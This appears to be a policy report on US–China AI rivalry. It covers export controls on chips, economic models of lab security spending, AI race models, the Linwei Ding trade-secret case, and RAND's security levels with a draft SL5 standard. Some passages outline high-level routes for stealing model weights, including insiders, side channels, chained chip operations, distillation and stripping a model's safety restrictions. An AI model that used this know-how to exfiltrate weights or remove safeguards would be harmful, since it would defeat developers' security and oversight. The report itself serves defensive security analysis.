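# US–China Competition in AI: Its Effect on Security Investment and Export Controls for Frontier Models

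## What do the United States and China compete for in AI, and what needs protecting?

Companies in the United States and China build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. According to an analysis in the National Law Review, the two countries control roughly 90 percent of the computing power behind frontier AI development. Stanford University's AI Index credits American organisations with 59 notable models in 2025 and Chinese ones with 35; no other country had more than eight. Both governments regard AI as a source of economic and military strength, so each has an interest in protecting what its own companies have built and obtaining what the other's have built. The United States combines security at the laboratories, to prevent theft, with export controls, which are rules on what may leave the country and who may receive it. China also restricts exports of some of its technology.

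American and Chinese AI companies have somewhat different goals. *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, Andrew Lohn's 2026 testimony to a commission that advises Congress on China, describes American companies as pursuing the most capable system regardless of cost, and Chinese companies as pursuing wide adoption with free models that are good enough for many uses. This fits usage on OpenRouter, a service that directs requests to many different models, where Chinese models accounted for about 61 percent of the text by mid-2026. Published estimates put the best Chinese models only months behind the best American ones (Lohn's figure is about half a year). A country that competes for wide adoption has less use for the latest American model, and Lohn thought China's motives for theft had been limited until recently. He thought they were growing because the leading models now give an advantage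 in cyber operations, and because Anthropic had withheld its Mythos model from general release, which left theft as the only way for China to find out what the model could do.

### Frontier models and the four assets

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. RAND, an American research organisation, used nearly the same definition in its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*. A model loses this status as better ones appear. Developers build frontier models from data, algorithms and computing power. Training is a long calculation that adjusts a very large set of numbers until the model performs well. Running the finished model to answer a request is called inference.

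A rival could gain four things from this process: the trained weights, the methods behind them, the model's answers, and the chips. These four most directly affect who can build or run a frontier model. Laboratories also hold other things worth stealing. Miles Brundage's *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* lists product plans and customer identities, and Lohn points to the thousands of undisclosed software flaws that AI companies have found with their own models.

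Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them and the matching code can run the model. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, writes in *lock down the labs*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, that a finished model is a large file on a computer. A network intruder or an employee with access could copy that file, and the owner, who would still have the original, might not notice. The weights tend to be more exposed once the model is in service. According to *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on hiding weights in the memory of AI chips, training usually happens on purpose-built clusters under tight control, whereas inference runs on rented processors and in shared data centres, from a file that stays the same through millions of requests.

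A thief who takes the file gains nearly all of the owner's advantage in that one model without paying for the research or training. Copying a stolen model costs almost nothing, but serving it to millions of users still takes a great many chips, so *CloakLM* understates the expense when it puts the marginal cost of reusing or serving one at close to nothing. Many of the restrictions on what a model will do are also in the weights, and *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, warns that an adversary could remove them and redistribute the model.

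The gain from stolen weights fades, however, as the model's owner trains successors. *AI Security Priorities* says theft can erase "potentially years" of technological advantage. With the two countries months apart, that estimate looks high for the theft of one model, unless the model is unreleased and far ahead of anything public, or the thief can use it to speed up its own research. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed, publicly documented case of such a theft as of December 2025. This is weak evidence that none has occurred, since neither a spy agency nor its victim has much reason to disclose one.

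Weight theft is a problem only for closed models, because anyone may download and run the weights of an open-weight model. Developers of closed models keep the weights private and let customers send requests through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program call on another. Closed models are more capable on average, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and that capability attracts thieves.

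Algorithmic secrets are unpublished methods, code and experimental results that make training cheaper or models better. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) includes methods for designing and training a base model, refining it afterwards, and running it cheaply or well. One example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's judgements of a model's answers to train it further. A rival that learned this technique before it was published would not have gained a model to deploy, but it could have improved every language model it trained from then on.

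Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite a figure that between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power language models needed to reach a fixed level of performance about every eight months. At that pace, better methods alone made the same chips about 2.8 times as effective each year (2^(12/8)). A secret that by itself halves the computing power needed would therefore give a laboratory that lacks it roughly eight months of the field's algorithmic progress. This is a rough conversion from an average, and few single ideas save that much computing power.

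Secrets are harder to protect than weights because they sit in code, design documents, messages and people's heads. Participants in the RAND workshop said that some of the most valuable secrets are short enough to pass on in a conversation at a party. Brundage notes that staff also take what they know with them when they change employers. Lohn adds that the Chinese government has drawn AI researchers to China through inducements, such as the Thousand Talents recruitment programme, and through coercion.

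How long a stolen method stays useful depends on how soon the field supersedes it and how soon someone else discovers it independently. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give a range from weeks to years. They judge some insights more strategically valuable than any single model because methods, unlike a file of weights, can carry over to later models. The recipient still needs the chips, data and engineers to put the method to work. China's leading laboratories clearly have the engineers, but American policy tries to deny them the chips.

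Model outputs are the text, code and other answers that a model returns. The owner releases them by design, because they are what customers pay for. A rival can collect them in bulk and use them to train its own model, a practice called distillation. Lohn told the commission that Alphabet (Google's parent company), OpenAI and Anthropic have all accused China of doing this. Distillation gives the rival an approximation of the stronger model's behaviour, but not the weights or a full account of the methods. The approximation reflects one model at one date, so to keep up, the rival has to collect outputs again when a better model comes out. Brundage doubts that a company can do much to prevent distillation without making its product less useful to honest customers.

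Compute is the processing power that trains and runs models. Analysts measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP) or in chips. According to Lohn, Chinese companies have smuggled in billions of dollars' worth of controlled AI chips. They can also rent chips in a third country's data centre and use them over the internet, so that no chip enters China. Compute doesn't contain an American laboratory's know-how, but it lets a company use know-how it has developed or stolen, which makes the other assets more valuable to whoever takes them. A company can use a chip it has for several generations of models before newer hardware outclasses it, but it loses access to rented chips when the contract ends.

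US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the Senate in April 2026 that China had bought none of the AI chips Washington had newly allowed it to buy, according to Lohn. Beijing apparently preferred to build up domestic suppliers, even if that meant shortages in the near term.

### Laboratories and governments

The leading American developers, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, mostly keep their model weights closed and sell access to the models. The leading Chinese developers, Alibaba (Qwen), DeepSeek, Z.ai (GLM) and Moonshot AI (Kimi), mostly release their weights.

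American policy may be part of the reason Chinese companies give their models' weights away. Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, argue that when access to chips and foreign models becomes uncertain, a model that anyone can run and adapt locally becomes more valuable. They looked at how often developers made their own copies ("forks") of public code repositories for language models around major US policy events. The weekly rate rose by 0.143 forks per repository for repositories associated with China and by 0.012 for those associated with the United States. The timing suggests a link but doesn't establish a cause. Both governments had favoured open-source AI before the chip controls, and a company that wants more users would have reason to release its weights anyway.

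An American laboratory that keeps its weights closed has more to protect than a Chinese laboratory that publishes them. Both can lose unpublished methods and skilled staff, but only the American laboratory can also have its weights stolen.

This report refers repeatedly to several government bodies. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), in the US Commerce Department, runs export controls. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) helps private companies defend their networks. The AI Security Center of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals-intelligence service, can exchange information about threats with these companies. Lohn described BIS as underfunded and CISA as understaffed. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal testing body, evaluates both American and Chinese models. China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) administers a catalogue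 of technologies that companies may not export freely.

### How an export control works

An export control forbids sending a given item to a given recipient without a government licence. According to the Congressional Research Service, the American system rests on the Export Control Reform Act, and BIS administers the detailed rules, the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The exporter has to work out whether it needs a licence. According to BIS guidance (2020), this depends on what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it.

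BIS gives sensitive items a classification number on a published list, and a chart shows which destinations require a licence for which items. Items under Commerce's jurisdiction that are not on the list are labelled EAR99. Even these can require a licence if the destination is under embargo, the recipient is of concern or the end use is prohibited. BIS reviews each licence application under a stated policy, such as case-by-case review, in which it weighs the particular transaction, or a presumption of denial, in which it refuses by default.

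The rules on advanced AI chips combine these tests. Until November 2026, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), an exporter needed a licence to ship the chips to any of about forty countries, or to ship them anywhere to a company with its headquarters, or its parent's headquarters, in China. BIS then added a test of end use. An exporter now also needs a licence if it knows that the chips are going to a data centre, in any country, that will provide such companies with computing power above a set threshold. This changed BIS's earlier advice, described in WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), that selling computing capacity fell outside the EAR because the provider ships nothing to the user.

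The Entity List names foreign parties that BIS reasonably believes to be involved in activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy, or to pose a significant risk of becoming involved. A committee from the Departments of Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and, where appropriate, the Treasury generally decides which parties to add. Exporters need a licence for the items specified in a party's entry, even if that party is only an intermediary in the sale, and applications most commonly face a presumption of denial, according to BIS guidance. The first Trump administration used the list against the telecommunications company Huawei, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China*. A September 2025 Federal Register notice added Shanghai Fudan Microelectronics (HK), with a licence requirement for every item subject to the EAR.

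A listing has traditionally covered only the party it names, so a separate, unlisted subsidiary could keep buying. In 2025, BIS adopted a rule extending the restrictions to foreign companies at least half owned by listed parties. It has since suspended the rule until 10 January 2027 to match the trade truce with China, according to National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* (2026).

Of the four assets, only chips resemble the goods that export controls were designed for. The Commerce Department has tried applying the controls to models too. In June 2026 it sent Anthropic an unpublished letter requiring it to obtain licences before giving foreigners access to two new models. But laboratories are mostly left to protect weights, secrets and outputs themselves, and Lohn found that the state laws in California and New York required cyber defences only in general terms.

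| Asset | Main route of loss | Main policy tool |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Copying by an intruder or an insider | Security standards for laboratories |
| Algorithmic secrets | Conversation, documents and departing staff | Compartmentalisation and vetting; controls on disclosure to foreign nationals |
| Model outputs | Bulk collection through ordinary access, for distillation | Account checks and usage limits; information sharing among laboratories |
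| Compute | Smuggling of chips; rental through data centres abroad | BIS licences and the Entity List |

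## How does rivalry change what it pays to spend on security?

A laboratory deciding how well to protect its models and methods compares the cost of security with the losses it expects security to prevent. Rivalry between the United States and China affects both, because it can make a model more valuable, attract more skilled attackers and make delays more damaging. Some of these changes favor spending more on security and others favor spending less. A laboratory can also spend more and still end up less safe.

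### The basic model of security spending

Economists usually start from a model by Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*. A firm holds information that an attacker may try to steal. It would lose L if the attack succeeded, and the attack succeeds with probability v if the firm spends nothing more on security. If the firm spends z, the probability falls to S(z, v). The firm chooses z to minimise its total cost:

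z + S(z, v)L

The first term is the money spent on security, and the second is the loss the firm still expects. In the original model, L also reflects the chance that nobody attacks. A frontier laboratory can probably assume it will be attacked, so L here is the loss from a breach.

Gordon and Loeb assume that every extra dollar spent on security lowers the risk, but by less than the dollar before it. A firm should therefore keep spending until the last dollar reduces its expected loss by one dollar, which happens well before the risk reaches zero.

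They worked out the best level of spending for two families of functions, S = v/(αz + 1)^β and S = v^(αz + 1), where α (above 0) and β (at least 1) measure how much protection a dollar buys. For both, the firm should never spend more than vL/e, where e is about 2.718. This limit is about 37 percent of the loss the firm would expect if it spent nothing.

The 37 percent limit doesn't hold for every function. According to *Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016), a later paper on the model, the mathematicians Lelarge and Baryshnikov extended the limit to a large class of functions, while other researchers found exceptions. In *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, Willemson constructed a case that meets all the original conditions but where the best level of spending approaches 50 percent of the expected loss. When he relaxed one technical condition, it approached 100 percent.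 He began with threats that a finite sum can remove completely. Some defences at a laboratory are a little like this, such as keeping weights on machines with no outside connection, which prevents almost all remote intrusion.

### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented, and amounts are in millions of dollars. Suppose a laboratory that spends z on security has a breach risk of S = v/(0.01z + 1), where v is the risk with no spending. The first 100 of spending halves the risk, and another 200 halves it again. If v is 50 percent and the theft of its model would cost the laboratory L = 2,000, its best spending is (√(0.01vL) − 1)/0.01, or about 216, which leaves a breach risk of 16 percent.

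| Situation | Best spending ($ million) | Remaining breach risk |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory counts only its own loss (v = 0.5, L = 2,000) | 216 | 16% |
| Laboratory bears the whole national loss (L = 20,000) | 900 | 5% |
| Delay doubles the cost of each security dollar | 124 | 22% |
| Attackers try harder (v = 0.8) | 300 | 20% |
| Attackers try harder and delay doubles the cost | 183 | 28% |

A laboratory that counts only its own loss spends less than a quarter of what it would spend if it bore the national loss. Economists call the part of the loss that falls on others an externality. *Investing in Cybersecurity* adds it to the firm's private loss to find the spending that would be best for society. The externality could be very large for a frontier model. If a foreign spy agency used a stolen model only for its own cyber operations, the laboratory might lose no customers.

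The figure of 900 is probably too low for a real national loss of that size. Gordon and Loeb excluded national assets and catastrophic losses from their model because it treats a small chance of a huge loss as no worse than losing the average amount for certain. Few governments would see the two as equal, and a more cautious government would want the laboratory to spend more.

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) finds a similar gap in spending on AI safety, using a function of the same form as one of Gordon and Loeb's. A company that supplies a model to other businesses may invest too little in making it safe, because those businesses don't pay it for the full benefit. Tsoy's model covers errors such as bad legal advice and leaves out catastrophic risks, so it shows only that the incentive problem is general.

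Racing discourages laboratories from spending on security. Access checks and isolated computers take up engineers' time and slow down researchers, and a laboratory that fears being overtaken values that time more. If every dollar spent on security also causes a dollar's worth of delay, the laboratory minimises 2z + S(z, v)L, so it cuts its spending from 216 to 124 and the breach risk rises to 22 percent. A rule that slowed every American laboratory equally would remove the pressure that comes from competition among them, but not the pressure that comes from fear of falling behind Chinese laboratories.

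If rivalry makes attackers try harder, the laboratory spends more on security, but not enough to keep the risk from rising. In the example, its spending rises from 216 to 300, and the breach risk still rises from 16 to 20 percent. A growing security budget is therefore poor evidence that a laboratory has become safer.

At the best level of spending, the remaining risk is √(v/(0.01L)), so it rises with the attackers' skill, v, and falls as the laboratory's own stake, L, grows. If both rose by 60 percent, taking L to 3,200, the laboratory would spend 406 and the risk would stay at 16 percent. Rivalry therefore increases the risk unless it raises the laboratory's own losses at least as fast as it improves the attackers. That seems unlikely if most of the extra damage falls on the country.

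These results depend on the function. With S = v^(0.01z + 1) and a loss of 2,000, the laboratory would spend 570 at v = 0.8 and 607 at v = 0.9, but nothing once v passed about 0.95. Above that point, protection costs more than it saves a company that considers only its own losses. A laboratory that thought a determined state would get in regardless could also decide to spend nothing.

Large fixed costs widen the gap between private and national interests. Gordon and Loeb assumed no fixed costs, but protection against a state may require a new building or a redesigned computing cluster. Suppose a sealed facility costs 1,200 and reduces the breach risk to 2 percent. A laboratory that would itself lose 2,000 in a breach would have a total expected cost of 1,240 with the facility and about 532 with ordinary security, so it wouldn't build the facility. If it bore the national loss of 20,000, the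 totals would be 1,600 and 1,900, so it would build the facility.

### Attackers who respond

A spy agency can change its plans in response to a target's defences, but Gordon and Loeb treat the attacker as a fixed hazard. *The Adversarial Discount* (Bono, 2026) models a contest in which attacker and defender both choose how much to invest in AI. The attacker's investment strengthens its attacks and makes existing defences less effective. The more defences there are, the more the attacker gains from learning to evade them, so defensive spending can at first increase offensive spending. If the defences hold up well enough, further defensive spending eventually makes the attack unprofitable.

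Bono concludes that a defender facing such an attacker should spend more than the Gordon–Loeb model implies. Bono's model is about companies in general, and Bono assumed the shape of its functions rather than estimating it from real attacks.

Bono also argues that companies spend too much on private defences, which partly divert attackers to other targets, and too little on sharing information about threats, which helps everyone. Bono hasn't formally derived this extension. The argument matters for frontier AI because several laboratories have models of similar quality, and a thief may need only one of them.

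If a state tries to steal models from three laboratories like the one in the example, each with an independent breach risk of 16 percent, it has a 40 percent chance of getting at least one. If one laboratory raises its security spending to 900 and cuts its risk to 5 percent, the state's chance falls only to 33 percent. If all three do so, it falls to 14 percent. A single careful laboratory therefore can't do much for national security as long as its competitors are easier to breach, which is an argument for common standards.

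### Do chip controls make theft more attractive?

A Chinese developer that wants a better model can train one or steal one. Export controls make training more expensive, so they may increase what a theft would save. Suppose that training an equivalent model costs 500, and that a theft costs 100 to attempt and succeeds 16 percent of the time. The expected saving is 80, which is less than the attempt costs. If chip controls raise the cost of training to 1,500, the expected saving rises to 240 and the attempt becomes worthwhile. The laboratory would then face the more determined attackers in the table.

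The controls also make stolen weights less useful to a company, which would need chips to serve the model to customers. A spy agency running a few copies needs far fewer chips, so the controls would reduce its gain less. Algorithmic secrets that save computing power should become more valuable as chips become scarcer, provided the thief has enough chips to use them. On balance, the controls could therefore make some assets more attractive to steal and others less.

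This argument is based on incentives and needs evidence. Good evidence would be that attempted thefts from AI laboratories rose more after the controls than attempted thefts of similar technology the controls didn't cover. The data would be hard to get, and better models would have attracted more thieves anyway. Lohn attributed China's growing interest in theft to cyber operations and the withheld Mythos model, and both reasons would apply even without chip controls. Even if the argument is right, it doesn't show that the controls are a mistake, since the benefit of denying China computing power might outweigh the harm from the extra thefts.

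### Formal models of an AI race

The worked example assumed a cost of delay. Race models are meant to explain where that cost comes from. The best-known, from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), concerns precautions against an AI disaster, but security can slow a laboratory in much the same way.

In one model of an AI race, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, its capability minus its safety level, wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the team's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster. When μ is large, capability matters most, so a team gains little by choosing a lower safety level.

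A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 minus its enmity towards that team. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues then calculate the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices in which no team could gain by changing only its own.

The table gives the probability of disaster from their formulas, with μ set to 1.

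| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

More enmity always makes disaster more likely. Having more teams usually does too, except when capability matters a lot and each team knows only its own. In that case, with μ at 5 and enmity at 0.5, the risk of disaster falls from 3 percent with two teams to about 1 percent with five. This is because only weak teams take big risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

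In the model, disaster is at least as likely when teams know something about capabilities as when they know nothing, even about their own. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks, and a leader that sees a close rival has a reason to hurry. When every team knows all the capabilities, the leader's safety level equals its lead over the second team divided by its enmity, up to a maximum of 1. Below that maximum, halving the lead halves the safety level. The model doesn't include theft, but this result suggests that a rival that catches up by stealing could make the race more dangerous, because the leader would have a reason to take less care.

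This is not a general case for secrecy. Armstrong and colleagues point out that secrecy can undermine the trust that agreements between teams require. Real laboratories also know a good deal about each other because they can test each other's released models, so their position is much closer to the last column of the table than to the column where nobody knows anything.

Other work suggests that secrecy may not preserve a lead for long. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works, describes Toby Ord's study of the American atomic bomb project and the Soviet spies who penetrated it. Ord concluded that even with security like that at Los Alamos, where the bomb was designed, the key ideas behind powerful AI would leak and rivals would stay close behind. A laboratory that relied on secrecy to protect its lead, and planned to use that lead for last-minute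 safety work, might have very little time to do it.

Hatz also summarises a 2022 race model by Stafford and colleagues, in which closely matched competitors are especially dangerous. In that model, investing in safety can increase the overall risk because it encourages developers to deploy less mature systems sooner. Better security could have a similar effect if it made a laboratory more willing to build an AI model that would be very dangerous if stolen.

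The weakest assumption in *Racing to the Precipice* is that one team wins and the race ends. American and Chinese companies release competing models within months of each other, and the company that comes second still gets customers. A team that loses less by coming second has less reason to cut corners. The assumption fits better if the first laboratory to automate AI research would pull permanently ahead, or if governments believe that it would. The model also assumes that each team makes a single choice and that every precaution slows it down, but laboratories can adjust as they go, and some security measures barely slow them down.

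*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models the race over many rounds. Taking precautions reduces a player's gains and slows it down, while skipping them risks a setback that wipes out its gains. The players gradually copy whichever strategies do best. When the final prize is close and much larger than the gains along the way, skipping precautions tends to win out unless the risk of a setback is high. When the prize is far off, careful players generally do better, provided the risk of a setback or of getting caught is high enough.

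In Han and colleagues' model of short races, the group does better with precautions if the risk of a setback is above 1 − 1/speed, where speed is a careless player's pace divided by a careful player's. Players only tend to choose precautions for themselves if the risk is above 1 − 1/(3 × speed). If carelessness makes a player 50 percent faster, the two thresholds are 33 and 78 percent. Regulation helps when the risk is between them, because carelessness spreads even though everyone would be better off taking precautions. Below 33 percent, forcing players to be careful makes the group worse off.

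If skipping security made a laboratory 10 percent faster, the formulas imply that a rule would help at breach risks between the thresholds of 9 and 70 percent. The unprotected laboratory in the worked example, with its 50 percent breach risk, falls within this range, assuming that it would lose everything it had gained in a breach. But the upper threshold comes from a simulated population (100 players in the published examples) whose members imitate one another. A handful of laboratories, each with its own investors and view of the risks, might behave quite differently.

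### What happened in simulated races

Role-playing games can include things that the equations leave out, such as bribery, bluffing and theft itself. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 sessions of a game called Intelligence Rising, held between September 2020 and July 2024. Players usually formed four teams, two as governments and two as technology companies. Each turn, each team divided up its research effort and chose up to two other actions, which it could keep secret. A facilitator then decided what happened.

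Theft of model weights or algorithmic secrets was among the most common events in the games. Governments hacked companies and, less often, companies hacked each other. Some players used older methods, such as bribing a rival's employees. When a team pursued its research in secret, its success often depended on breaking into other teams' systems or defending its own. Teams also signed agreements to slow down and then secretly broke them.

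The games often ended with more than one team reaching the most advanced AI in the final turn. This is some reason to doubt the assumption in *Racing to the Precipice* that there is a single winner, although the games' rules allowed ties.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge the limits of this evidence. The three facilitators whose recollections they used had also helped design the game and write the paper, and had filled in written records for only 17 of the 43 sessions. Many of the players came from circles already worried about AI risk. The rules also gave every team a score for "cyber power" and invited it to act in secret, so it isn't surprising that players tried hacking. A real government would have to consider the chance of getting caught and the damage to its trade and diplomacy, which had little consequence for players. The sessions are therefore better evidence that informed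 people see theft as an obvious move in an AI race than of how often states would attempt it.

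## How could models and research secrets be stolen, and what would stop a state?

### The Ding case

Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, committed the best-documented theft of American AI secrets for use in China. According to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*, he uploaded more than two thousand pages of confidential information from Google's network to his personal cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned, he downloaded the material to his own computer. According to Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026), the counts of 500 and 1,000 files in news reports come from prosecutors' earlier and later accounts of the same theft.

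The files Ding took described Google's custom AI chips, its graphics processing unit (GPU) systems, its custom network card, and the software that joins thousands of chips into one supercomputer. The Justice Department's list includes no model weights. Google meant some of the chip designs to reduce its reliance on Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). A Chinese company that couldn't buy Nvidia's best chips would also want to reduce its reliance on Nvidia, but it would still need a factory able to make the chips.

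While he worked at Google, Ding was secretly involved with two Chinese technology companies. Rongshu offered him the post of chief technology officer. He founded Zhisuan in 2023 and told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports that, according to prosecutors, an intern used Ding's Google identification card to make it look as if he was at the office while he was in China promoting the company. Late in 2023 he applied to a government-sponsored programme in Shanghai that recruits technical talent.

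Prosecutors charged Ding in March 2024 with four counts of stealing trade secrets, according to Fortune (2024). A new indictment in February 2025 raised this to seven counts and added seven of economic espionage. Economic espionage carries up to 15 years in prison per count, compared with 10 for theft of trade secrets, and requires proof that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government. In January 2026 a jury found Ding guilty on all fourteen counts.

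In August, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions. He found too little evidence that Ding had known or intended, during the months he was copying the files, that he would benefit the Chinese government. Ding applied to the Shanghai programme only after he had finished the uploads, which weakened the prosecution's case. The ruling leaves open whether Chinese officials gained anything from the theft.

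Chhabria upheld the trade-secret convictions and on 1 September sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison. Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026) also reports two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution. The Justice Department is appealing to have the espionage convictions reinstated, according to Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026), and Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

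In his August ruling, Chhabria called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" (Atkins, 2026, *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*), but at sentencing he called it a "systematic, brazen effort". If the August description is right, the case is more worrying for Google, because even a disorganised thief got away with two thousand pages.

On 19 October 2026, the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, the start-up programme MiraclePlus and three firms linked to MiraclePlus. It used a 2023 law against the theft of trade secrets. The government first applied that law in February 2026, against a Russian broker of stolen American cyber tools, according to Baker McKenzie. The State Department says MiraclePlus gave Zhisuan seed money in return for a stake. MiraclePlus denies investing, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google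 AI secrets case*. China's commerce ministry opposed the sanctions and said the country's AI achievements had nothing to do with stolen secrets.

### Other thefts, and what remains unproven

Insiders also steal for American rivals. Anthony Levandowski downloaded thousands of files from a protected server of Google's self-driving car project, and a judge sentenced him to 18 months in prison for stealing a trade secret. According to the Justice Department, the judge called it the biggest trade-secret crime he had ever seen. The case had no link to China, but the method was much like Ding's.

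Accusations of Chinese espionage have a mixed record in court. Under the first Trump administration's "China Initiative", prosecutors brought a series of cases against academics of Chinese origin, most of which failed, according to The Wire China. The Biden administration ended the programme in 2022. The trade-secret charges against Ding have held up better because the government could show which files he copied and what he told investors about them. Nicholas Eftimiades, a former defence official who tracks such cases, noted that Ding had openly advertised Google's technology in China.

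A professional spy would avoid that, so prosecutions probably overrepresent careless thieves who need customers and investors. We can't use prosecutions to estimate how often intelligence agencies succeed.

*High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* (Arnold, 2025) cites an April 2025 report by Gladstone AI, a consultancy whose staff had unusual access to the industry. Gladstone judged that China's spying capabilities probably already gave it access to important intellectual property at American laboratories, including model weights. This is an informed suspicion, and Arnold doesn't identify a stolen model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no publicly confirmed theft of a closed frontier model's weights up to December 2025.

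### RAND's five security levels

The industry usually judges these defences on a scale from RAND's 2024 report on securing model weights. The report lists 38 distinct ways to reach the weights. Broadly, an attacker can run unauthorised code on the laboratory's machines, use stolen credentials, get around access controls, exploit weaknesses specific to AI systems, intercept data, enter the building, tamper with equipment before delivery, or recruit or coerce staff. Even if a laboratory blocks every route through the network, an employee could still copy the weights onto a portable drive and take them out of the building.

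RAND graded security by the strongest attacker that a system could probably stop.

| Level | Attackers the system can probably stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Skilled professionals looking for an easy target |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state cyber agencies |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable state agencies |

SL4 and SL5 differ in how much priority the state gives to stealing the model. An agency that routinely attacks many companies may give up on a well-defended one, but if it has orders to obtain a particular model, it will keep trying for years and use methods it would normally hold back.

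Assigning a level takes judgement, because a laboratory can't arrange a real top-priority attack to test its defences. Ding's case allows a rough estimate for one company. RAND's SL3 is meant to stop insiders, so Google's protection of those documents in 2022 and 2023 evidently fell short of that level. Google may have guarded its model weights better, since far fewer engineers need to handle weights than need to read documents about chips and data centres.

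The best available estimate for the industry dates from May 2025 and comes from Lisa Thiergart, who co-leads the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit effort to make the top level achievable. In her conference talk *Security* (Thiergart, 2025), she estimated that most frontier laboratories were finishing SL2 and moving towards a solid SL3. She thought the most advanced might be starting on some SL4 measures and that some laboratories were much further behind. Laboratories don't publish their levels, and she called this her own estimate. Her organisation exists to close the gap, which gives her a reason to stress it, but she also works closely with the laboratories' security staff.

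The estimate is well over a year old, and the laboratories have probably improved since. But they are unlikely to have reached SL5, because the chips it requires weren't on sale in March 2026, when the Task Force published its draft standard.

### What the draft standard would require

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati et al., 2026) describes what it would take to protect against a state's top-priority operation. The draft, version 0.1, covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as new buildings and new chips. Contributors include security staff from OpenAI and Anthropic and a former cybersecurity director of the NSA, though they don't necessarily endorse the whole draft.

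Thiergart and colleagues consider an attacker equivalent to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of anything public. The attacker can spend years and up to $1 billion on the operation, and can use infrastructure and access that its state has built up over decades. The main target is a laboratory close to automating AI research completely. At that point, they expect a model's value to come increasingly from the research it does inside the laboratory, and less from serving customers.

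They want to protect research and software as well as weights, and to prevent sabotage as well as theft. Thiergart argued in her talk that sabotage would still matter if China drew level, because a laboratory that lost weeks or months just as AI research began to accelerate might never catch up.

The first requirement is an air gap, meaning the laboratory's protected network doesn't connect to the internet or any other outside network. The network can cover several sites, including an office in a city, if encrypted links join them. Traffic on each link must pass through at least two encryption devices from different manufacturers, so that a flaw in one doesn't expose it.

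Within this network, the weights stay in smaller zones called weight enclaves. An enclave occupies a single facility and contains only the systems that need direct access to the weights, such as those that train the model, run it or study its internal workings. Every program that runs there must first pass testing and carry a cryptographic signature, which proves that an authorised person approved that exact version. Researchers can't write and run code interactively inside an enclave. They do most of their experiments in the wider protected network, which has looser rules, and send requests to the model in the enclave.

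The buildings would resemble the rooms where American agencies handle their most secret intelligence. Entrances have two interlocking doors so nobody can follow an authorised person in, wireless devices are forbidden, and walls and equipment racks block radio signals. The shielding contains the signals that computers give off as they work. The Gladstone report that Arnold cites describes an attack that revealed the structure of a small model solely from the power its hardware consumed.

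AI chips would need new security features. In an ordinary server, the main processor controls the AI chip and can often read its memory, so an intruder who takes over the server may reach the weights. Thiergart and colleagues want the AI chip to keep its own keys, decrypt the weights only within itself, block the rest of the server from accessing its memory and reject unsigned code. It would also encrypt data sent to neighbouring chips and resist physical tampering. Nvidia's Blackwell chips have some of these protections, but those protections rely on a secure area of the server's main processor, and commercial designs generally aren't built to withstand an attacker with physical access.

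Even a chip that runs only approved operations could leak data, because an attacker might combine several operations, each harmless alone, into a sequence that exports it. Researchers have proposed having the chip check the order of operations, or merging operations into larger blocks verified in advance. Laboratories have to negotiate either feature with chip makers well ahead, since engineers can't add it to a finished design.

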